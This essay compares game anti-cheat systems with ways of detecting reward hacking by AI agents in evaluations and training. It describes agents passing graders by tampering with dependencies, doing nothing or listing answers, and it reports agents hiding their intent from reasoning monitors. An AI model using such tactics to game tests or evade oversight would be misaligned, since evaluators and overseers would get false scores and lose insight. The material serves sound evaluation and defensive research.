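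An anti-cheat driver that starts with the game can miss a cheat that loaded earlier and removed its traces. Riot calls this the "Who loads first?" problem. Its driver, Vanguard, traditionally loads when the computer starts, as does the driver used by FACEIT, a platform for competitive play. Some cheat developers responded by tampering with the software that starts Windows so that their cheats would load even earlier.

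Other cheats moved to separate hardware. A direct memory access (DMA) card plugs into the PC and reads the game's memory without going through Windows. It sends the data to a second computer, which can show the cheater where opponents are. The main defence is the IOMMU, a component that controls which parts of memory each device may read. Pixelbots work only from the picture on the screen, so checking memory reveals little about them. Some send their mouse movements from a separate device.

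### Attestation by hardware

A compromised PC can also report that it has passed every check. Attestation addresses this by having hardware produce evidence about what the PC loaded. Secure Boot checks the signature on the program that loads Windows. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that stores keys where software can't read them and keeps a record of what has loaded. In remote attestation, a server examines this evidence. Xbox's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) describes the evidence as covering every important step of the start-up process.

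Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 required Secure Boot and a TPM from its public test in October 2025 and planned remote attestation for its launch that November. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains that Microsoft's servers check the settings because cheaters could fake the result of a check on their own PCs. This applies the idea behind an authoritative server to a security check. But a game server can calculate a player's position itself, while an attestation server has to rely on evidence from the player's hardware.

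In June 2026 Riot used similar evidence to make Vanguard less intrusive. Windows can now add every driver it loads to a running record in the TPM. Koskinas describes the record as a cumulative hash, which has the general form

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *d*ₙ)

where *d*ₙ identifies the newest driver, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous value of the record and *H* is the hash function. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, as in the replay logs that Haeberlen and colleagues used for Counter-Strike. A cheater who loads a vulnerable driver therefore can't remove it from the record afterwards, and Vanguard can check the record without having run since start-up.

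Players whose PCs meet all of Riot's security requirements can now choose to run Vanguard only while they play. About 35 percent of players qualified when the option appeared, and about 3 percent had hardware that could not support it.

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and firmware beneath it. In December 2025, Mohamed, of Riot's anti-cheat team, reported that some motherboards signalled to Windows that their protection against DMA devices was active during start-up when it wasn't. A hardware cheat could use this brief lack of protection to place code in memory before Vanguard loaded. Four large manufacturers released firmware updates, and Riot announced that it would stop certain players from starting Valorant until they had installed them. A CERT/CC (2025) security note includes Gigabyte's confirmation that the flaw affected its products, which supports Riot's finding.

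### Battlefield 6 and the faked TPMs

Electronic Arts (EA) has published unusually detailed figures on what happens when cheat makers respond to a new requirement. Its shooter Battlefield 6, released in October 2025, requires Secure Boot and a TPM. EA never expected these to end cheating, and GamesRadar+'s *Battlefield 6's anti-cheat system has already blocked over 330,000 bad apples* quotes its statement that Secure Boot was not "a silver bullet".

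EA's *Battlefield 6* anti-cheat report for May 2026 explains that the company had made allowances for PCs that did not fully meet the TPM requirement, because some motherboards had faults that players hadn't caused. Cheat makers exploited these allowances by imitating a compliant TPM. The table shows EA's estimates of the share of matches harmed by at least one cheater.

| Date | Matches affected | Circumstances |
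|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2026 | 5.61% | The day before EA turned on new detection features |
| 19 May | 3.14% | Most cheat makers began faking TPM compliance |
| End of May | 5.09% | The fakes got round some of the new features |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA was warning players but not yet blocking them |

The fall and recovery in May fit EA's account well, but they don't prove it. Ranked play started on the same day as the new features and gave people another reason to cheat. The rate is also an estimate that includes suspected cheaters, and EA revises it later. For example, EA raised the end-of-May figure to 5.52 percent in its next report.

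In August, EA changed the definition after finding that reports against skilled players, especially those in vehicles, had inflated the rate. It also began strict TPM enforcement on 28 August. By then, 98.76 percent of players complied, and EA believed that most of the rest were faking compliance or had links to cheating or bots. The others were legitimate players who still needed to fix their PCs.

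Under the new definition, the match infection rate fell from 4.64 percent at the start of August to 2.89 percent on 25 August, three days before enforcement began. It rose to 3.24 percent by the end of the month (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). Enforcement therefore didn't cause the fall, and its three days in August are too few to judge its effect.

EA's count of blocked attempts is even harder to interpret, because both better detection and more cheating would raise it. The count rose from 226,592 in June to 439,945 in September. The September figure comes from Kicevski (2026), *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*.

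### What cheats cost and how often they work

The price of cheats offers another way to measure whether these defences work. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied 80 websites that sell them, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites operate openly, with customer reviews and credit-card payments, and charge between $10 and $240 a month. Because sellers don't publish their accounts, Collins and colleagues estimated each site's revenue:

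monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visits that lead to a purchase

For the last term they used a standard range for online shops, 0.7 to 4 percent. This gives total revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. Both ranges are wide because of that one assumption. Payment records from a lawsuit suggest that even the upper estimate may be too low. They show that one site sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the model's maximum was 3,699.

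Collins and colleagues then tested the defences of 11 popular shooters. They wrote 14 tests, most of which imitated one part of a cheat, such as changing a game file or adding code to the running game. They ran each test in the game's menu and during a match, and recorded whether the attempt failed, crashed the game or led to a ban. They ranked the defences by both how much each one caught and how severely it responded.

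They also monitored the status pages of nine cheat sellers for 37 days to see how often cheats worked. The table lists the games from strongest to weakest defence, with Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 tied.

| Game | Where its anti-cheat runs | Average time that cheats worked | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 70% | 29 |
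| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 98% | 3 |

Kernel access alone did not make an anti-cheat system strong. Warzone's kernel driver missed all the kernel-level tests. Overwatch 2 ranked above both Warzone and Apex Legends without a kernel driver, partly because it banned accounts for less serious offences and required a new phone number for each account.

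Games with stronger anti-cheat tended to have cheats that were more expensive on average (a correlation of 0.948) and that worked for less time (−0.765). The number of players had almost no correlation with price. Still, every game except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one cheat that worked throughout the period in which Collins and colleagues tracked it.

Even with only 11 games, the correlation with price is too strong to plausibly be due to chance. The correlation with working time is less certain because it depends heavily on Valorant at one end and on Team Fortress 2 and Battlefield 1 at the other, and those last two had only four monitored cheats between them. The remaining eight games show almost no pattern. For example, cheats for Battlefield 2042, which ranked third, worked more of the time than those for Warzone, which ranked eighth.

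The published results also contain an error. They give game age a correlation of 0.443 with price and −0.297 with anti-cheat strength, which is mathematically impossible if price and strength correlate at 0.948. A wrong sign would explain this and would not affect the main findings.

The correlation does not show that strong client-side defences caused the higher prices. A company that invests in these defences may also update its game more often or have better server-side defences. Updates alone can break cheats. Half of the monitored cheats for The Finals stopped working within a day of one small patch.

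Collins and colleagues excluded server-side defences, so Counter-Strike 2, which reportedly analyses play on its servers, may be better protected than its rank suggests. They also excluded cheats that need special hardware. For ethical reasons, they did not buy and run real cheats, so their tests could not measure how well a system recognizes known ones. An effective defence should make cheats more expensive and make them fail more often, but the study can't establish how much of either effect comes from the checks it tested.

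*Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by three of the researchers, Collins, Muench and Chothia, describes defences that go beyond searching for cheats. One gives each player a slightly different build of the game and changes it regularly, so a cheat that relies on fixed memory locations may work on only one build. Vanguard also keeps important values in a region of memory that only approved parts of Valorant can read.

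Anti-cheat systems now scan for DMA cards, so cheat makers disguise the cards as ordinary devices such as network adapters. According to the talk, the next conflict will be over the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. The talk also argues that anti-cheat companies respond to vulnerable drivers faster than ordinary security companies do, but it cites only a handful of cases.

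### The cost of privileged anti-cheat software

Software that can inspect an entire computer is a risk to the computer's owner. Dorner and Klausner compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a computer and give an attacker access to it. They gave each system one point for each of seven traits it showed: evading detection, disguising code, starting with or before the operating system, allowing remote control, sending out information, manipulating network traffic and resisting removal. They classed any system with four or more points as rootkit-like.

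FACEIT scored 5 and Vanguard 4, which met the threshold. BattlEye scored 3 and Easy Anti-Cheat 2, which did not. Flame, a real rootkit discovered in 2012, scored 5. The scores measure how closely a system's techniques resemble a rootkit's, not harmful intent, and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Much of the evidence comes from people who took the software apart, including cheat developers. Riot's new option to run Vanguard only during play would remove the point for starting early and lower its score to 3, below the threshold, although Vanguard would have the same privileges while the game was running.

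Riot can disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely if someone finds a serious flaw in it. Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who took over this feature could gain access to the kernel. This danger has some precedent, since one of their references is a 2021 account of an Easy Anti-Cheat exploit that put unsigned code into protected programs.

Anti-cheat software can also weaken a computer's other defences. FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that checks kernel code before it runs. Vanguard's newer option requires players to turn the same feature on. But the 2025 talk describes Vanguard suppressing another Windows protection, which detects changes to the kernel, so that it could add its own traps for unsigned code. Players who accept this rely on Riot to protect the kernel at least as well as Microsoft did.

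Even innocent mistakes can affect many people. In August 2026, EA traced an increase in game crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat software, a preview version of Windows and the low-level code in some processors.

### File checks in agent sandboxes

Designers of agent environments use simpler versions of these checks. They can compare a hash of the test files with a hash of the originals, restore clean copies before grading, or put the files in storage that the agent can read but not change.

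These measures work well against an agent that simply edits a test. On SWE-bench Verified, restoring the files defeated every such edit that CAISI found. File checks also take few resources, and they suit tasks in which the tests must examine something that is still running in the sandbox and can't easily be copied elsewhere, such as a web server.

Restoring a file makes an edit harmless but can erase the evidence of it. By hashing the file before restoring it, a designer can find and review the runs in which the agent changed it. A changed file is not proof of cheating, because programmers often update tests as part of their work. Ghosh avoids this ambiguity by telling the agent that it may change only one file.

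The original hash and the program that checks it have to stay out of the agent's reach, just as Call of Duty's attestation checks run on Microsoft's servers.

Even a well-placed file check is weaker than moving the grader out of the sandbox, because it protects only the files on its list. A cheat could change a game in memory without altering its files, and an agent can likewise leave the test files intact but change something they depend on, such as the shell in Terminal-Bench. Read-only storage has the same limitation. BenchJack could still fake some results on SWE-bench Pro after a patch made its main folder read-only.

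The agent works in the sandbox before the grader runs, so the grader has Riot's "Who loads first?" problem even if a designer extends the file checks to the shell, every library, and eventually the sandbox's operating system, as game companies did on players' PCs. An evaluator can solve this by starting a fresh container for grading, whereas a game client has to run on the player's PC. File checks are then needed only for files that have to stay in the sandbox, such as the visible tests the agent runs while it works.

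## Detecting cheating from behaviour

Anti-cheat software on a player's PC searches for the cheat itself. A server can instead search for the cheat's effects, since an aimbot or wallhack is useful only if it changes how someone plays. This can expose cheats that evade every check on the PC, but the evidence is indirect. The server has to determine whether a person could have played that way, which is difficult because some honest players are extraordinarily good.

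### What gives a cheater away

Many shooters save each match as a replay file, which records where the players stood, where they looked, when they fired and whom they hit. A detector can analyse the file after the match, when the servers are less busy. *Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes HAWK, a detector built using replays of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, which imitates the way experienced players judge a recording. It follows each player's actions over time and calculates 28 statistics for the match. It also checks whether the player's shooting fits their grasp of the game, so someone who moves like a beginner but aims like a professional looks suspicious.

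A high hit rate alone is weak evidence of an aimbot, because skilled players also hit often. HAWK therefore also measures timing and variation. Honest players typically take longer to react than cheaters, and their reaction times vary more. Most aimbot users favour one part of the body, usually the head. Wallhack users kill more opponents through walls and smoke. They also tend to be on guard just before a fight, while honest players check for enemies at irregular times.

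Three of HAWK's developers later built XGuardian, a detector that relies mainly on the direction a player is looking (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026). It examines about 1.5 seconds of play around each kill and calculates how fast the player's aim moves, how that speed changes and how sharply the aim turns. An aimbot can cause jumps and reversals that no human could make. A wallhack can cause too little movement, because the player aims at the right spot in advance and waits for the opponent to walk into it. XGuardian can't detect cheating by players who get no kills, or by those who only pass hidden information to their teammates.

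### Detection rates

The HAWK data cover 5,950 ranked matches on a commercial gaming platform, which had labelled about 10 percent of the players as cheaters. In the final test, HAWK caught 642 of 884 aimbot users but also flagged 2,326 of 8,163 honest players. For wallhacks, it caught 869 of 1,025 users and flagged 2,347 of 9,249 honest players. An operator can configure HAWK to flag fewer players. With the setting that favoured accuracy, it flagged 275 honest players in the aimbot test and caught 305 aimbot users.

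Some of these apparent false alarms were cheaters the platform had missed. Over the next 65 days, the platform banned 250 of the 4,673 supposedly honest players HAWK had flagged. Zhang and colleagues also asked three experts to review another 60 apparent false alarms, and the platform confirmed that 12 had cheated. Even if 12 in every 60 of the false alarms were cheaters, HAWK would still have flagged about a fifth of honest players.

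XGuardian reports recall of up to 90.7 percent and a false positive rate of 4.1 percent on test data from 5,486 Counter-Strike 2 players, including 350 cheaters. Recall normally means the share of cheaters caught, but both figures here are averages over cheaters and honest players, weighted by group size, so they mostly reflect the results for honest players. The published totals imply that the best of six test setups caught about 93 percent of cheaters and flagged about 9 percent of honest players. The default setup caught about 76 percent of cheaters and flagged about 10 percent of honest players.

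Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a cheat detector when most players are honest. In XGuardian's default test, a detector that never flagged anyone would have classified about 93 percent of players correctly, while XGuardian classified about 89 percent correctly. XGuardian still appears to improve on HAWK, because it also performed better on HAWK's own aimbot data.

### When most players are honest

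Between 6 and 10 percent of the players in these data sets were cheaters. *GAN-Aimbots* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2022) treats 1 percent as a more realistic figure, which makes false alarms much more important.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 players cheat, and that a detector catches 95 percent of cheaters and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest players. It flags 95 cheaters and 99 honest players, so only about 49 percent of the flagged players are cheaters. In general,

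share of flagged players who cheat = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of all players who cheat, *d* is the share of cheaters whom the detector catches and *f* is the share of honest players whom it flags. The table applies this formula to the published detectors, assuming that 1 percent of players cheat and that the detectors' error rates stay the same.

| Detector | Cheaters caught | Honest players flagged | Flagged players who cheat |
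|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| XGuardian, default test | 76% | 10% | 7% |
| HAWK, aimbots | 73% | 28% | 3% |
| HAWK, aimbots, cautious setting | 35% | 3% | 9% |
| HAWK, wallhacks | 85% | 25% | 3% |

A second detector can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the worked example, if the second had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 99 percent of the players flagged by both would be cheaters. In practice, both detectors may flag an unusually skilled honest player.

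### A cheat trained to look human

Behavioural detection relies on the assumption that a cheat moves the mouse differently from a person. Kanervisto and colleagues tested this assumption with an aimbot trained on recordings of human play. During training, one neural network generated mouse movements and another learned to distinguish them from the recorded ones. In the shooter Doom, the aimbot raised players' accuracy from 31 to 43 percent, about as much as a mild conventional aimbot.

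The researchers measured detection by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of cheaters it misses equals the share of honest players it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50 percent. When judging single shots, the detector's error rate was 13 to 22 percent for conventional aimbots. For the human-like aimbot, it was 38 to 42 percent if the detector had never seen that aimbot and 26 to 28 percent if it had trained on examples. When 1 percent of players were cheaters and a missed cheater counted as much as a false accusation, the detector was hardly better than no detector against this aimbot.

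People also struggled to spot cheating. Three experienced judges watched 30-second clips and marked 11 percent of those with the human-like aimbot as definite cheating, compared with 4 percent of the honest clips. They marked only 51 percent of the clips with a strong conventional aimbot as definite cheating, though three ordinary players recognized it every time. The experienced judges said they were cautious because they knew of honest players who looked inhumanly skilled.

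More evidence makes detection easier. When the detector had been trained on the human-like aimbot and combined many shots from a game, its error rate came close to zero, though not reliably. Alangari and Alharbi describe a similar result in Quake, where a detector could identify automated players with over 95 percent accuracy from at least 200 seconds of movement. A new cheat is harder to catch because its movements aren't in the training data. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes in a player's behaviour and building profiles of how known cheats move.

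XGuardian caught 18 of 22 cheaters whose aim resembled that of honest players in at least one respect. This is encouraging, but none of the 22 had adapted their play to XGuardian.

### Human review and delayed bans

A banned player can lose everything they have bought for their account, so both HAWK and XGuardian leave the final decision to people. In the process the XGuardian study describes, several reviewers must agree before a ban, and a separate team hears appeals. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, community members have also been asked to judge recordings of other players.

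Reviewing hours of play is slow, so XGuardian marks the moments and movements that led it to flag a player. In a small test with four former reviewers, the marks mostly shortened the work. All four correctly cleared a skilled player whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged, although two were less confident than they had been about a similar case without its help.

On the platform that supplied the HAWK data, banning a player took an average of 5.9 days for aimbots and 4.5 days for wallhacks. HAWK can analyse a match in about four minutes, excluding human review.

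Some delays in banning cheaters are deliberate. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company that sells its game may wait until the refund period ends before banning a cheater. It may also wait until complaints rise and then ban many cheaters at once to restore confidence. Meanwhile, honest players have to put up with the cheaters.

Delaying bans can also protect the detector. An immediate ban would help cheat makers work out what triggered it, much as frequent scores help a competitor learn about hidden test data. A mass ban gives them less information, though they usually update their products within a few days of one.

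### Reading an agent's transcript

An agent leaves a fuller record than a player. Its transcript lists the commands it ran and their output, and often includes reasoning the model wrote before acting. A reviewer can see that an agent edited a test, whereas a game server has to infer that a player is using an aimbot from how their aim moves. It is harder to tell whether the edit was cheating or ordinary work.

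Evaluators often use a quick check to select transcripts for closer review. CAISI, for example, had people confirm the successful cheats that its AI reviewers reported. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a pipeline that first searches for patterns such as download commands and then asks Claude Sonnet 5 for a verdict. The model receives the task's rules and a warning that most candidates will be false positives.

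*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models detect reward hacks. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding work, of which 249 contain no reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks range from editing tests to making code look better than it is.

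The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it compared them in groups. The paper calls this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and gives hacked and clean transcripts equal weight. It is therefore not the share of hacks that the model found. If half the transcripts contained hacks, random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the result for single transcripts is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no clean transcripts in that test but missed most of the hacks.

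Comparison probably helps because a hack stands out beside normal work. The models identified the type of hack better when more of the transcripts in a group were clean, which is useful because most real transcripts are clean. They recognized edited tests fairly well but had trouble with hacks that depended on the purpose of the task. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the work or the agent had admitted the shortcut.

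More recent results are better. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six data sets, including TRACE. The two best models with full results, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were over 93 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.5 and 2.2 percent of clean examples, respectively. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35 percent.

Long transcripts with tool use were harder to judge. On TRACE and another data set of this kind, the four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other data, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The data sets also differ in tasks and types of hack, so length and tool use may not explain the whole drop.

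False alarms still matter at these error rates. If 1 percent of transcripts contained a hack, and a detector caught every hack but also flagged 2.2 percent of the clean transcripts, less than a third of its flags would be correct.

### What to do with a detection

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed cheat | Effect on later behaviour |
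|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the player | An honest player loses an account | Other players keep meeting the cheater | Cheat makers may adapt |
| Discard the evaluation run | The evaluator loses a valid result | The score is too high | The model stays the same |
| Repair the environment | An engineer spends time on a harmless case | The flaw remains | The exploit stops working |
| Penalize the model in training | The model learns to avoid honest work | The model learns to cheat | The model adapts to the detector |

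Discarding a run is less drastic than banning a player, because the evaluator can usually run the task again. But discarding runs can bias the score. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, leaving out those runs makes it look better than it is. Counting them as failures avoids this, but then every false alarm lowers the score.

An imperfect detector is best used to guide repairs to the environment. It doesn't have to catch every agent that exploited a flaw, because an engineer can check a flagged transcript, and one confirmed case may be enough to find and close a flaw that affects thousands of runs.

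A penalty in training is different because it makes the detector part of the reward. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, give a simple formula for this in a study of simulated players who can see hidden information. At the end of a game, the cheater's final reward becomes

*r*′ = *r* + *λ* log(1 − *D*)

where *r* is the reward from the game, *D* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the player cheated, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The second term falls as suspicion rises. A simulated cheater can therefore earn more either by cheating less or by cheating in a way the detector doesn't recognize.

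A developer who penalizes suspicious transcripts gives an agent the same two options. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the penalty creates a causal path from the agent's actions through the detector to its reward. Training can then reinforce cheating that the detector misses, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning during coding tasks. This revealed far more reward hacking than looking only at actions and outputs. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A small amount of this training improved the agent. With too much, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped showing its intentions in its reasoning, which made the monitor less useful.

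Oversight may also become harder for other reasons. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute examines how well current oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken them.

Some detectors may withstand use as a training penalty better than others. *HackTrace* (2026) describes a detector that reads a coding model's internal activity as the model writes. When the researchers used this detector as a penalty, the model cheated less often than with any other penalty they compared, and the detector continued to detect shortcuts. A detector based on the words in the model's output failed in the same role. The researchers have yet to test the internal-activity detector on other models and benchmarks or against adaptive attackers.

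A developer who uses a penalty therefore needs a separate way to tell whether cheating has fallen or only become harder to see. A detector that never contributes to the reward can help, as can human review of a random sample of transcripts, including ones nobody flagged.

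## When the rules reward the wrong thing

A grader that the agent can't tamper with can compute every score correctly and still reward the wrong outcome. A game server is less exposed to this problem because its designers' rules define the game. A rifle shot, for example, does whatever damage the rules assign it. A task such as "fix this bug" has no complete set of rules, so the grader uses a substitute, usually a test suite, and code can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

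Game rules can have gaps too. Suppose a server handles a trade by giving the item to the buyer and then taking it from the seller. If something interrupts the trade between these steps, both players have the item. The server made the copy itself, without anyone altering it or sending it false information, and its records show two legitimate owners. Developers can repair this item-duplication bug by making the trade a single operation that either finishes or changes nothing. They know what to repair because they can state the rule that trading must not create items. For a coding task, people may not be able to list all the rules in advance.

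### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

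The game calculated the score correctly, and the agent was playing well by the game's rules. The mistake was to treat the score as a measure of how well the agent raced. DeepMind (2020) describes this as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent intermediate rewards so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, an agent with potential-based rewards gains reward for getting closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving away, so going in a circle earns nothing.

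### When a substitute reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely replace the true reward with a substitute, or proxy. They compare policies, which are ways for the agent to choose its actions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ for which

*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′)

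where *J*₁ is a policy's average total reward under the proxy and *J*₂ is its average under the true reward. Switching from *π* to *π*′ then looks like an improvement but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

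The main result covers agents that can choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. For these agents, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, which simplifies nothing that matters, or rank them all equally, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

The robot example shows why random choice matters. Suppose the robot cleans the whole house on a random 40 percent of days and does nothing on the rest. It averages 1.2 points a day under the true reward but only 0.8 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning just the attic every day earns 1 point under both. The proxy therefore gives a higher score to cleaning just the attic, although the owner would prefer the robot to clean the whole house on 40 percent of days.

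Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with an added condition. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the more discouraging result seems to fit them better.

But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It covers any pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition: reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a baseline, such as typical human driving. By that standard, an imperfect test suite can be good enough if the agent trained on it does at least as well as the baseline.

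### Points for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied its Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. It found flaws in seven when checking whether an agent needs the intended ability to complete a task, and in seven when checking whether a passing result means that the agent completed the task.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. In these cases the grader checks only that the booking records have not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

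| Benchmark | What the grader missed | Error in the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Agents that did nothing | 38 too high |
| τ-bench | Agents that listed every possible answer | 40 too high |
| WebArena | Irrelevant text and empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| KernelBench | Programs that fail on inputs of a different shape or memory layout | 31 too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attack commands that appeared in a log but never ran | 32.5 too high |
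| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Correct work on websites that had changed since release | 28 too low |

These errors are not directly comparable, because the τ-bench figures measure how much a trivial agent could gain, whereas the KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs an earlier AI system had written. Fixing one rule doesn't fix gaps in the others. For example, CAISI found that its own version of CVE-Bench counted some server crashes as successful attacks.

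### Tests that reject correct work

A grader can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). The rate is probably lower among the easier tasks OpenAI did not audit, but those 82 alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

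In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. One set of tests required a function name that did not appear in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

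Such tests can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A good programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed the tests.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found that 9.4 percent of the benchmark had tests that covered too little, but a review by AI agents and a researcher found only 4.1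 percent, so even reviewers looking for faults may disagree about what the tests should have required.

### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees several trains, is told which ones go east and has to write a general rule. The rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual grader applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks the directions. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule, and their answers passed the check.

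Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars and grading each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took this shortcut on four and the smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. GPT-5 mini took it more often when it had more time to reason. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule.

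The researchers believed that GPT-4o and some other models had not been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and none of these models took the shortcut. This is weak evidence about what causes shortcut-taking, because the researchers had to guess how companies had trained their closed models. Two Olmo 3 models that did have such training also took no shortcuts, although a version with longer training took 13.

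A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and the other with the renaming check. With the usual grader, the model's scores under the two checks began to diverge at about step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The result covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a model can learn a shortcut from an incomplete grading rule without any tampering.

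### More and better tests

The renaming check is easy to devise because names obviously should not matter in these puzzles. For most software, someone has to think of many separate tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming problems to measure the effect of extra tests. One group earned rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per problem.

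In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. The larger set of tests removed this inflation but barely improved the model. On new problems, the two groups finished only 0.2 points apart, and both did better than before training. The untrained model already produced the wrong programs that earned rewards, so training had probably not taught it a new way to cheat. Larger models or longer training might give a different result, as the late divergence in Helff and colleagues' experiment suggests.

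Each new test takes work to write and may reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even the complete record of a training run does not help detect wrong answers that the grader accepted. Finding them requires other evidence, such as an independent audit of some answers. Even with a proof checker, people still have to choose the right theorem to prove.

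### Judging by maintainers' standards

Software projects have maintainers who decide whether a change is good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to fix the bug.

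Maintainers' judgments also vary. When METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 percent, and METR's estimate allows for this. The agents also couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can, so the result doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work.

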